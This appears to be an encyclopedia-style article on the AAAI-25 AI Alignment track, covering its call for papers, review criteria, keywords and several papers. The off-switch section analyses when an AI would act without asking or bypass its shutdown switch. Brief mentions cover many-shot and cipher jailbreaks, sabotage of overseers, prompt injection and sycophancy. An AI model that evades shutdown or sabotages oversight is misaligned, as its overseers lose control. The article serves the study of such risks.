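# The AAAI-25 Special Track on AI Alignment

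## The track, its chairs and its rules

The AAAI-25 Special Track on AI Alignment (AIA) was a set of 66 research papers that appeared at the 39th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Philadelphia in early 2025. It was the conference's first track with that name. The organisers defined AI alignment as ensuring that the goals and actions of AI systems accord with human values.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society whose yearly conference covers the whole field. In the main call for papers, AAAI (2024) invited work on machine learning, language processing, computer vision, planning, robotics and ethics, among other subjects. Conferences in computer science fill much of the role that journals fill in other fields. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the accepted papers are published in the proceedings.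 The 2025 conference ran in Philadelphia from 25 February to 4 March. In the programme overview, AAAI (2024) scheduled the technical papers for the middle four days, with tutorials before them and workshops after.

Most AAAI papers go to the main track, where every reviewer applies the same criteria. A special track has its own call, chairs and criteria but shares the main track's reviewing schedule and proceedings. The usual argument for a special track is that general criteria can undervalue some kinds of work. Reviewers for the older special track, AI for Social Impact, weigh how well a technique fits a problem of social importance, where a main-track reviewer might look chiefly for technical novelty. Papers in that track were already winning their own awards in 2020, according to AAAI's list of past prizes, and AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI for Social Impact* announced that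 the track would continue in 2025. AAAI said it was introducing the alignment track "this year", although the two previous conferences had included tracks on safe and robust AI under other names.

### Language models and human feedback

Many of the track's papers concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this across trillions of tokens produces a model that writes fluently, but the procedure does not favour helpful answers over harmful ones.

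Developers therefore train the model further. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

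P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because without it, training tends to produce answers that the reward model rates well but people do not. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods are affected by flaws in the comparisons. People disagree with one another and misjudge answers they cannot check, and an attacker can insert false judgements into the data.

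### Purpose and chairs

The organisers argued in AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* that the track was needed because, as people build more capable systems, it becomes crucial to make sure of those systems' goals and actions. They said this requires both understanding the risks and researching ways to reduce them. They listed eight topics, including reward modelling, superintelligence and public participation.

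The chairs said they wanted academic researchers to treat alignment problems as fundamental questions, "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", meaning research that makes systems able to do more. The wording implies that alignment did not yet have that standing in 2024. A separate track is a slightly awkward way to achieve it, because although the track gives alignment papers suitable criteria and a visible place in the programme, it also separates them from the main track, where most capabilities research appears.

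Five people chaired the track, and in its list of organisers AAAI (2024) gave their affiliations at the time:

- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped to devise the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine has reason to let a person turn it off.
- Lindsay Sanneman, also of MIT, had studied how people come to understand what an AI system or robot is trying to achieve, partly with Julie Shah, one of the two program chairs of AAAI-25.
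- Cem Anil, of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had led work on "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests until the real model does the same.
- Joe Benton, also of Anthropic, worked on tests of whether a model could sabotage the people and procedures overseeing it.
- Yoshua Bengio, of the Montreal institute Mila, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning and was chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

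Two of the five chairs worked for a company that builds the kind of system many submissions would examine. The other three came from universities and research institutes, which fits the organisers' hope of influencing academic opinion.

### Submission and review

Authors in the alignment track followed the same submission process as other AAAI-25 authors. They registered an abstract by 7 August 2024, sent the full paper by 15 August, and selected the AIA track when they submitted. AAAI allowed seven pages of technical content, with extra pages for references only. Authors also had to complete a reproducibility checklist, and AAAI expected them to join the reviewer pool unless they had a strong reason not to.

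AAAI's general rules let authors use a language model to polish their own prose but banned text generated by one, except where authors presented it as part of their experimental analysis. That exception mattered particularly to this track, because without it a paper on how attackers get harmful answers out of a chatbot could not have printed any of the answers.

Each person could be an author on at most ten submissions across the main track and both special tracks. The alignment track's call for papers has the same limit but lists the second special track as "SRRAI", the abbreviation for the previous year's track on safe, robust and responsible AI. This looks like a leftover from an older text. The submission instructions have the right names.

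Reviewing took place in two phases, under the rules in AAAI's *Review Process*. In the first, two reviewers read each paper. If both were sufficiently negative, AAAI rejected the paper without letting its authors respond, and notified them on 14 October. Every other paper went on to a second phase with additional reviewers, who could not see the earlier reviews until they had submitted their own. Authors whose papers reached this phase could then respond to all their reviews between 4 and 8 November. The reviewers and the senior members of the program committee considered those responses when discussing the papers, and final decisions followed on 9 December.

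The reviews were double-blind, so authors and reviewers were not supposed to know each other's identities. AAAI still let authors post preliminary versions of their papers online under their own names, but told reviewers not to look for them.

Early rejection made the review criteria more important. Two reviewers who considered alignment a marginal subject could have had a paper rejected before its authors could reply. This was less likely in the alignment track, where reviewers assessed each paper's relevance to alignment.

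AAAI also ruled out transfers between the main track and the alignment track, so authors with a borderline paper had to decide in August which track's criteria suited it better. If the alignment reviewers judged a sound paper off topic, it could not move to the main track. The 66 published papers therefore include only work that was submitted to the alignment track and accepted by its reviewers, and do not cover all the alignment research at AAAI-25.

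### The four criteria

AAAI described the alignment track's criteria as "similar but slightly different" from the main track's. The two sets differ in substance as well as wording.

| Matter for reviewers | Main track | Alignment track |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | To the AAAI community | To a problem central to developing safe and secure AI that accords with human values |
| Novelty | Significance and novelty of the contribution | A new method, or a new perspective or analysis |
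| Evidence | Theoretical or empirical soundness of the claims | Enough evaluation to prove the work useful for achieving or understanding alignment |
| Earlier work | No separate criterion | A place within the alignment field, with its previous approaches and methods |
| Clarity | Clarity of exposition | No separate criterion |

The largest change concerns evidence. Besides judging whether a paper's claims held up, as main-track reviewers did, alignment reviewers had to judge whether the work helped with alignment, which is harder to establish. A paper can show convincingly that a new training method raises a model's score on a harmlessness test without showing that the model is safer in use. The phrase "achieving or understanding" gave some leeway to theorists, who may have no system to test, and the accepted papers do include mathematical and philosophical work.

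The criterion on earlier work was also more demanding than it might seem. Main-track authors had to cite the relevant refereed publications too, but AAAI excused them for not knowing all unrefereed work, though it warned that reviewers might take such work into account if it was widely known. A good deal of alignment research first appears unrefereed, as preprints, company reports and posts on online forums. An author from another field, such as computer vision, could have met the general citation rule and still struggled to show how a paper fit into the alignment field.

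The alignment track's criteria are structured at least as much like those for AI for Social Impact as like the main track's. Reviewers for the social impact track also assessed a paper's engagement with earlier literature on its problem, the novelty of its approach and the quality of its evaluation. In both special tracks, reviewers judged a technique by what it did for the problem the paper addressed. The main track instead favoured papers of interest beyond a single sub-area of AI, which could have counted against a specialised alignment paper.

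### Papers, sessions and awards

The alignment papers came out on 11 April 2025 as volume 39, number 26 of the conference proceedings, one of 28 issues. The issue is 586 pages long and its contents list has 66 entries (AAAI, 2025), so the papers average just under nine pages each.

Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 3,032 acceptances from 12,957 submissions (23.4%) for the whole conference in its *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*. If those acceptances include the special tracks, the alignment track made up about 2% of accepted papers. The 23.4% rate does not show how hard it was to get into the alignment track, because Paper Copilot does not count that track's submissions separately and the track's reviewers used different criteria.

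AAAI published a separate schedule of talks for the alignment track, as it did for the main track and the social impact track, and later added a separate list of the alignment posters to the programme page. All the tracks held their poster sessions in one hall of the Pennsylvania Convention Center, for two hours in the early afternoon of 27 and 28 February and 1 March, so people who had come for other subjects could also see the alignment work.

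Some authors probably gave talks while others only showed posters. Underline, which hosts conference recordings, lists *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, and *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by Shijie Xia and colleagues, as "technical papers". It labels an alignment paper by Raghav Gupta and colleagues a "poster" (Underline, 2025).

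None of the conference's outstanding paper awards went to the track. AAAI announced three winners at the opening ceremony on 27 February, along with a fourth from the social impact track, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 outstanding paper award winners* (2025). The three dealt with making good collective choices from limited information about people's preferences, correcting errors in systems that combine neural networks and logic, and planning under uncertainty. The fourth studied bias in plant photographs collected by volunteers. AAAI's awards page lists this last paper under "AI for Social Alignment", so readers could mistake it for a paper from the alignment track.

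The same page has no alignment category for 2025, so little can be read into the absence. One appears for AAAI-26, with a best paper award for a study of how language models' answers compare with public opinion around the world. AAAI had also recognised work on the subject before the track existed. Its outstanding paper at AAAI-23, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, dealt with inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what someone wants from their behaviour, and with what happens when the assumptions linking the two are wrong. Skalse and Abate published another paper on inverse reinforcement learning in the alignment track two years later.

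## What counted as alignment, compared with safe, robust and responsible AI

The alignment track's reviewers had to judge whether each paper was about alignment, with the call for papers as their main guide. The organisers of the special tracks on AI safety at AAAI's two previous conferences had described their subject quite differently.

### Safety as reliability

The Special Track on Safe and Robust AI (SRAI) began at AAAI-23. In AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, the organisers pointed out that AI was spreading into medicine, robotics and safety-critical systems, although many of the algorithms in use could not guarantee safety and handled uncertainty poorly. They wanted systems that withstand disturbances, failures and unfamiliar circumstances, with some assurance that they will avoid unrecoverable situations. They also invited algorithms that can analyse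 the safety of other systems or guarantee their own.

This is close to how a control engineer sees safety. Someone decides in advance what the system must do or avoid, and researchers study whether it will always comply, not whether the requirement is the right one. For example, a delivery robot might be required to stay at least half a metre from people. In safe learning, the robot keeps that distance even while it is still learning by trial and error. Uncertainty quantification attaches a probability to its estimate of where a person is standing. Engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that the robot meets its specification, and online verification to check this while it runs.

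For AAAI-24, the organisers "expanded" the track, as they put it in that year's general call, AAAI's *Main Technical Track*, and renamed it Safe, Robust and Responsible AI (SRRAI). AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* keeps most of the earlier text and adds a fourth aim, mechanisms for building responsible and trustworthy systems. It also adds three topics: transparency and interpretability, fairness in decision making, and problems specific to generative AI. Its examples of generative AI problems include hallucination, where a model states invented facts fluently, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

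Chuchu Fan of MIT, Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University chaired both the track on safe, robust and responsible AI and the later alignment track. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras joined them as chairs of the alignment track. The papers on safe, robust and responsible AI fill 976 pages in the printed edition (AAAI, 2024), compared with 586 for the alignment papers a year later.

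Fairness involves values as well as reliability, since people have to decide what a fair loan decision is before anyone can test for one. The 2024 track had therefore already moved some way towards questions of value. But its organisers still described their purpose as pushing "the boundaries of AI systems' reliability", and authors could not select fairness as a keyword.

### Alignment as agreement with human values

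The AAAI-25 organisers asked whether a system's goals and actions accord with human values, so the specification itself is open to question. A delivery robot required to stay half a metre from people could follow that rule perfectly and still behave badly, because people on a narrow pavement would rather it stopped than squeezed past.

AAAI listed eight topics for the track and said that the list was not exhaustive:

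- Value alignment and reward modelling: how to model the preferences of a diverse population and make systems follow them. A single reward model gives equal scores to two answers if half the raters prefer each, so it treats a question that divides people as one on which nobody minds.
- Scalable oversight and control: how people can supervise increasingly capable systems and keep them within safety rules set in advance. A reviewer may be unable to check ten thousand lines of code unaided, for example, but able to check the faults that a second model points out.
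- Robustness and security: how to build systems that work well in new environments, or when someone is deliberately trying to misuse them.
- Interpretability: how to understand what goes on inside a model and explain it to different audiences, from engineers to people affected by its decisions.
- Governance: which policies and regulations would spread the benefits of AI widely and its risks fairly.
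- Superintelligence: how to control and monitor systems that surpass people "in some respects". On that wording, a system need not be better than people at everything.
- Evaluation: how to test whether models are safe and whether alignment techniques work, including with methods centred on people.
- Participation: how to involve affected people and communities in choosing the values that systems should follow. Someone who rates answers for a reward model supplies data, whereas participation in this sense gives people some say over the aim.

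The topics overlap a good deal. A method for supervising a system more capable than its supervisors would count as both oversight and superintelligence, and work on any topic needs evaluation. The organisers left it to researchers, mainly those working on value alignment and participation, to define human values and say whose should prevail when people disagree.

### The keywords

Authors also selected keywords, which conferences commonly use to match papers with reviewers. The table groups all 18 keywords from AAAI-24 and all 12 from AAAI-25 by subject.

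| Subject | SRRAI track, AAAI-24 | Alignment track, AAAI-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | Safe AI systems; safe learning; safe control; safe decision making under uncertainty | Safety constraints |
| Robustness | Robust AI systems; robustness against perturbations; robustness against distribution shifts | Robustness |
| Explanation | Explainability and interpretability | Interpretability |
| Uncertainty and faults | Uncertainty quantification; risk quantification; anomaly detection and explanation; model misspecification detection and explanation | None |
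| Proof and checking | Formal methods; online verification | None |
| People working with machines | Safe human-machine interaction | None |
| Generative AI | Factuality and grounding; security risks; privacy preservation | None |
| Human values | None | Value alignment; preference modelling |
| Human control | None | Scalable oversight; corrigibility and controllability; superintelligence |
| Society | None | Governance; participation |
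| Testing | None | Evaluation |
| Anything else | None | Other |

Only the first three subjects appear in both lists, and their keywords fell from eight in 2024 to three. Security lost its keyword but was still part of the robustness topic, and a paper with a formal proof could still be listed under "robustness", "safety constraints" or "other". Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, gained a keyword (misspelt "corribility" by AAAI), although it was not one of the eight topics.

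### Two borderline cases

Suppose a researcher proves that an image classifier tolerates small changes to its input. If the classifier f labels an image x as a stop sign, the theorem has this form:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i

An attacker can then alter every pixel by up to ε, in any pattern, without changing the label. At AAAI-24 this paper would have fitted at least two keywords exactly, robustness against perturbations and formal methods. At AAAI-25 it still fitted the robustness topic, but the reviewers also had to judge its relevance to alignment. The theorem doesn't concern values, and it would still hold if the original label were wrong or if the classifier sorted people's faces for a purpose that most of them opposed.

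The researcher could reply that a system cannot act on anyone's values if altering a few pixels changes what it recognises. This is a reasonable argument for treating robustness as a precondition of alignment. The reviewers evidently accepted some version of it, because the 66 papers include work on verification.

Suppose that raters choose a flattering but wrong answer over a blunt, correct one in 73% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices scores the flattering answer about one point higher, and training then pushes the language model towards flattery. The reward model predicts the raters accurately, and no component has malfunctioned. The language model may flatter people consistently across different wordings and subjects, so it could do very well on the usual tests of robustness.

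A paper on a model that flatters its users was central to the AAAI-25 track, under value alignment and preference modelling. It would have been harder to place in the 2024 call, where no keyword clearly covered it. Two keywords could have applied at a stretch, since the reward model is arguably a misspecified model of what people want and a wrong answer is a failure of factuality, but neither keyword refers to preferences or human feedback. Work on flattering models therefore became more central between the two calls, while proofs about classifiers became less so.

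### Whether the new track replaced the old one

The general call for AAAI-24 announces three technical tracks: the main track, AI for Social Impact, and Safe, Robust and Responsible AI (SRRAI). The AAAI-25 edition of AAAI's *Main Technical Track* lists AI Alignment in place of SRRAI. The preface to the 2025 proceedings, published by AAAI, names only the social impact and alignment tracks as special tracks.

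AAAI does not seem to have said that alignment replaced SRRAI, though it is a natural inference. When the organisers enlarged SRRAI in 2024, they said they had expanded it, but in 2025 they said they were "introducing" an alignment track. None of the five SRRAI chairs became a chair of the alignment track.

Whoever drafted the alignment call most likely started from AAAI's call for its social impact track (AISI). The alignment call's submission limit mistakenly refers to "AISI and SRRAI", and the same sentence appears in the 2024 social impact call. The 2024 SRRAI call has no section on submission limits, so the mention of SRRAI is probably not evidence that the organisers adapted that track's page. The alignment and social impact calls share other wording too, including the rule against transfers and a line about "review criteria unique to this track". Adapting the social impact call would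 also explain why the two tracks' review criteria are so alike.

Most likely, alignment took over SRRAI's place in the programme and part of its subject, while much of the work on reliability went to the main track. AAAI (2025) listed a paper by Shuyang Dong and colleagues on monitoring and control for safe human-machine interaction in the main track, under philosophy and ethics of AI. It also listed one there by Emily Yu, Đorđe Žikelić and Thomas Henzinger on using runtime monitoring to repair neural controllers and their safety certificates. Each subject had a keyword in the 2024 special track but not in the 2025 one.

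The same part of the main track also included papers that would have suited the alignment track. Haoran Ye and colleagues worked on measuring the values of people and of AI systems. Jessica Woodgate, Paul Marshall and Nirav Ajmeri used the ethics of the philosopher John Rawls to make agents fairer as they learn social norms.

The track was AAAI's first with "alignment" in its name, but AAAI had covered the subject before. At its conference two years earlier, it ran a track on safety and gave a prize to research on inferring what people want.

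### AAAI-26: the same call, more papers

For the next conference, held in Singapore in January 2026, AAAI (2025) kept the eight topics, four criteria and 12 keywords unchanged, including the misspelling of "corrigibility". The submission limit now correctly referred to "AISI and AIA". Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman stayed on as chairs, and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University joined them. Cem Anil, Joe Benton and Yoshua Bengio left, so the track no longer had a chair from an AI company.

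The alignment track's contents list has 106 papers (AAAI, 2026), 61% more than in 2025. Over the same period, the number of papers under review in the main track nearly doubled, to roughly 23,000 (AAAI, 2026, proceedings preface). The growth rates for accepted papers and submissions are not directly comparable. AAAI scheduled ten sessions of five papers each for the alignment track, so nearly half its papers had a talk.

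Much of the older subject was also still on the schedule. Yuval Shapira and Dana Drachsler-Cohen spoke about certifying robustness against attackers who change a limited number of input values, which is close to the classifier proof described above. In the same session, Boyuan Chen and colleagues presented a way to get harmful answers out of language models by using ciphers.

Other papers could count as evaluation or interpretability, but their connection to whether an AI system's goals accord with human values is less obvious. They include a benchmark for essay writing in Chinese, a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look, and a system for explaining melanoma diagnoses.

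The linguist Mark Liberman received the AAAI-26 call by email and wrote about it in Language Log's *Alignment* (2025). He observed that the old word "alignment" had been gaining new meanings and broader uses for decades, and mentioned his own recent part in a programme for "aligning" autism research. One of his readers objected to the definition, arguing that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning, rather than the systems themselves. The governance topic partly meets that objection, because it covers how people develop and deploy models.

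The conference's general call, reproduced on the listing page *AAAI 2026*, describes the AAAI-26 track differently from the track's own page. Its summary includes economic incentives, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "safe-by-design engineering", with formal safety cases as an example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Formal methods had lost their keyword in 2025, so this summary suited the researchers behind the older track better than the alignment page did. The AAAI-27 edition of AAAI's *Main Technical Track* has almost the same text.

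### AAAI-27: a rewritten call

The organisers made their first substantial changes for AAAI-27, due to take place in Montréal in February 2027. AAAI (2026) listed ten topics and 22 keywords. Eleven of the keywords were new, and the other 11 came from the original 12, with the spelling of "corrigibility" corrected.

The organisers replaced the keyword superintelligence with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They still asked how to control systems that may surpass people, but dropped the qualification "in some respects". They also asked how people can oversee systems that conduct AI research, including safety research, and how to recognise when that oversight is failing.

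One of the two additional topics is the interaction between people and AI systems, including how to measure manipulation, emotional reliance and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them). The other is the effect of many AI systems acting together, within organisations and across society. The participation topic now includes how a system should behave when people's values conflict. The organisers asked, under the evaluation topic, what happens to a measurement when the system recognises that it is being tested.

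Some of these additions restore subjects from 2024. Prompt injection and human-AI interaction now have keywords. The flattering language model fits the track even better than before, because "manipulation and sycophancy" is also a keyword.

The image classifier is a more doubtful case. The 2025 robustness topic covered systems that "work well" in new or adversarial environments, but the 2027 version covers systems that keep important alignment or safety properties there. The researcher would now have to argue that an unchanging label is such a property, which is easy for stop signs but much harder for a standard collection of animal photographs.

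AAAI also added a fifth review criterion, for rigorous measurements, studies, datasets, benchmarks and tools that other researchers can build on. A dataset built carefully but with familiar methods could have scored poorly under the earlier criterion on novelty. If a study involves human participants, reviewers must consider whether its design is appropriate.

Hadfield-Menell, the only person to have chaired the track in all three years, now chairs it with Mitchell Gordon, also of MIT. Ravindran, formerly of the SRRAI track, is one of the two program chairs for the whole conference, according to AAAI's (2026) list of organisers. The rule against transfers remains, but alignment papers were due on 21 August 2026, 24 days after main-track papers, so authors could withdraw a paper from the main track and resubmit it to the alignment track. AAAI was due to send decisions on 30 November 2026,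 and by early December it had apparently not released any figures for submissions or acceptances.

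## Papers on human values, oversight and shutdown

AAAI lists the alignment papers by author, not by topic. The count below is informal and based on titles, with each paper under the one topic it seems to fit best. Another reader would probably classify several of them differently.

| Topic in the call | Papers |
|---|---|
| Robustness and security | 25 |
| Value alignment and reward modelling | 19 |
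| Evaluation | 8 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Scalable oversight and control | 4 |
| Governance | 3 |
| Participation | 1 |
| Superintelligence | 0 |

Two topics account for two-thirds of the track. Two of the four oversight papers are about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This is much the same problem as supervising a superintelligence, on a small scale, although no title contains the word "superintelligence". The one participation paper, by Michaela Benk and colleagues, is about what users expect of standards for trustworthy language models.

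A few papers have only a slight connection to alignment. *LLMs in the Classroom*, by Gavin Witsken, Igor Crk and Eren Gultepe, is about questions written with AI help and what people thought of them. *Risk Controlled Image Retrieval*, by Kaiwen Cai and colleagues, is about image search, and would have suited the 2024 track's keyword on risk quantification better than any keyword in the 2025 list.

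### When an AI has reason to avoid shutdown

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the goal while switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. Russell co-wrote the paper, and Hadfield-Menell later chaired the alignment track.

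In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is:

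Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The two terms are the gain over switching off and the gain over acting at once. Here they are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. If the person chooses rationally, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the person choosing well. If the person in this example made the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting. If the person erred more often, the robot would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this implication, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

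Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the rational person and the shared goal but gave the AI information the person lacks. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

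| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she lets it run. The overall average is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75, the highest of any plan. The best plan for both of them therefore has the assistant acting without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

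The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then run only matching code, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

Partial communication is less reliable. They showed that for any number of possible messages, there is a game in which allowing the AI one more message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message can't lower the best achievable payoff, but it can allow a better plan in which the AI usually acts alone. Giving the person more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if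 she sees the whole number.

The AI avoids shutdown only when doing so raises the person's own payoff, so one could object that none of this is bad for her. Garber and colleagues replied that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, so maximising it in ways that reduce human control can still be worrying. This is reasonable, but it means that the danger comes from a flaw in the payoff function, and their model does not represent such flaws. They also left open how often such situations arise in practice, and their game has only one round, in which asking the person carries no penalty. Their result does undermine the hope, encouraged by the original game, that an AI sharing people's goals would automatically defer to them.

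### Inferring what people want from what they do

In the original game, the robot treats the person's decision as evidence of what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to whole sequences of behaviour. An IRL algorithm assumes a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with given preferences would act, and uses it to infer a reward function that would explain the person's actions.

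Several reward functions may explain the same actions. Researchers then call the reward function partially identifiable, and observing more of the same behaviour does not reveal which one is correct. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding ten points to every option that someone faces at a particular moment does not change which one she should choose.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that the ambiguity is more serious for people who weigh the future in the way that people seem to. Most IRL research assumes exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has the weight

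d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

Behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k greater than 0.

Exponential discounting is the only kind under which plans never change merely because time has passed. Skalse and Abate used a gym example to show how plans can change under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits +30 and going home 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership intending to exercise. Once she has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

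Such a person could behave in three ways. A "resolute" person sticks to the plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees going home and never buys it.

The naïve person's behaviour also fits a different set of rewards: +1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and nothing afterwards. Under both sets, buying looks one point better than going home, and when the time comes to exercise, exercising looks one point worse than going home. The two sets therefore predict the same choices and the same rate of occasional mistakes. But if delay did not matter (γ = 1), the best choice under the first set would be to exercise, for a total of 13, and under the second it would be to buy the membership and go home. An assistant meant to serve her long-term interests could not tell from her behaviour whether to encourage her to exercise.

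Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this for all three kinds of person, allowing for some random error in their choices. In nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, for any reward function there is another that produces identical behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person discounts, so the problem is likely to be worse in practice.

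The strongest reason to doubt that this matters much is that an observer need not rely on a single environment. If the gym-goer could get the benefits without the exercise, her choice would show whether she valued them. The observer could also ask her. Earlier researchers had studied how to combine observations from several environments, though only for exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate claimed only that IRL "alone" can be insufficient. Their theorem is a good argument against inferring values purely by watching people, but it does not show that values can't be discovered.

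It also leaves open the moral question of whether an assistant should help a person do what they wanted when they bought the membership or what they want now, which is to go home. In the next year's track, AAAI lists a paper by Vijay Keswani and colleagues on a related problem, aligning AI with human feedback that changes over time.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare answers rather than observe their behavior. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined what a reward model learned from such comparisons. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. They compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without this dataset and one with it.

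They first had a version of GPT-4 label every answer for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They then fitted a regression:

reward = prompt effect + Σ β(feature) × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

Each β, called a feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. As intended, harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the model trained without the dataset to +2.09 in the model trained with it, on a scale running from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence also moved in the intended direction, falling from 1.40 to 0.81, but it still earned points.

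The paper's second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people rejected. It fell from 43% to 26%. The 26% includes 8% of pairs that the earlier model had scored correctly. According to the abstract, the 26% applies to pairs on which GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed, but the calculation in the paper covers the whole dataset.

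For the third measure, alignment robustness, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes of tone were the only significant cause. For example, when a preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 13%.

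"Resistance" is a questionable name for the second measure, because it suggests that the reward model has failed to learn something the raters clearly expressed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a reward model that had learned the raters' tendencies perfectly would disagree with about 27% of their choices between answers whose scores differ by one point. The data suggest much of this kind of noise. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and where the reward model disagreed with the human raters both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the raters only 34% of the time.

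Revel and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguous pairs were partly responsible. They also warned that different language models may assign different labels, and that using one language model to judge the alignment of another may be circular. The evidence of a lasting preference for style is more persuasive than the 26% figure, because noise alone would not make a reward model favour eloquence.

Other researchers in the track also studied the quality of comparisons. Qi Lin and colleagues argued, in the words of their title, that data with "high and consistent preference difference" are better for reward models. In the AAAI-26 track, Yifan Xu and colleagues presented a training method designed to handle preferences that flip.

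### Debate as help for a weak supervisor

Noisy comparisons are a bigger problem when people can't judge the answers at all. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this with two language models, a weak one in the place of the human supervisor and a strong one in the place of a future system. The weak model labels some data, and researchers train the strong model on those labels. They hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the strong model learns the task that the labels point towards without copying all the mistakes. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

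PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to improve the labels by having the strong model help the weak one. Because the strong model may be wrong or misleading, they had two copies of it argue for opposite answers, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

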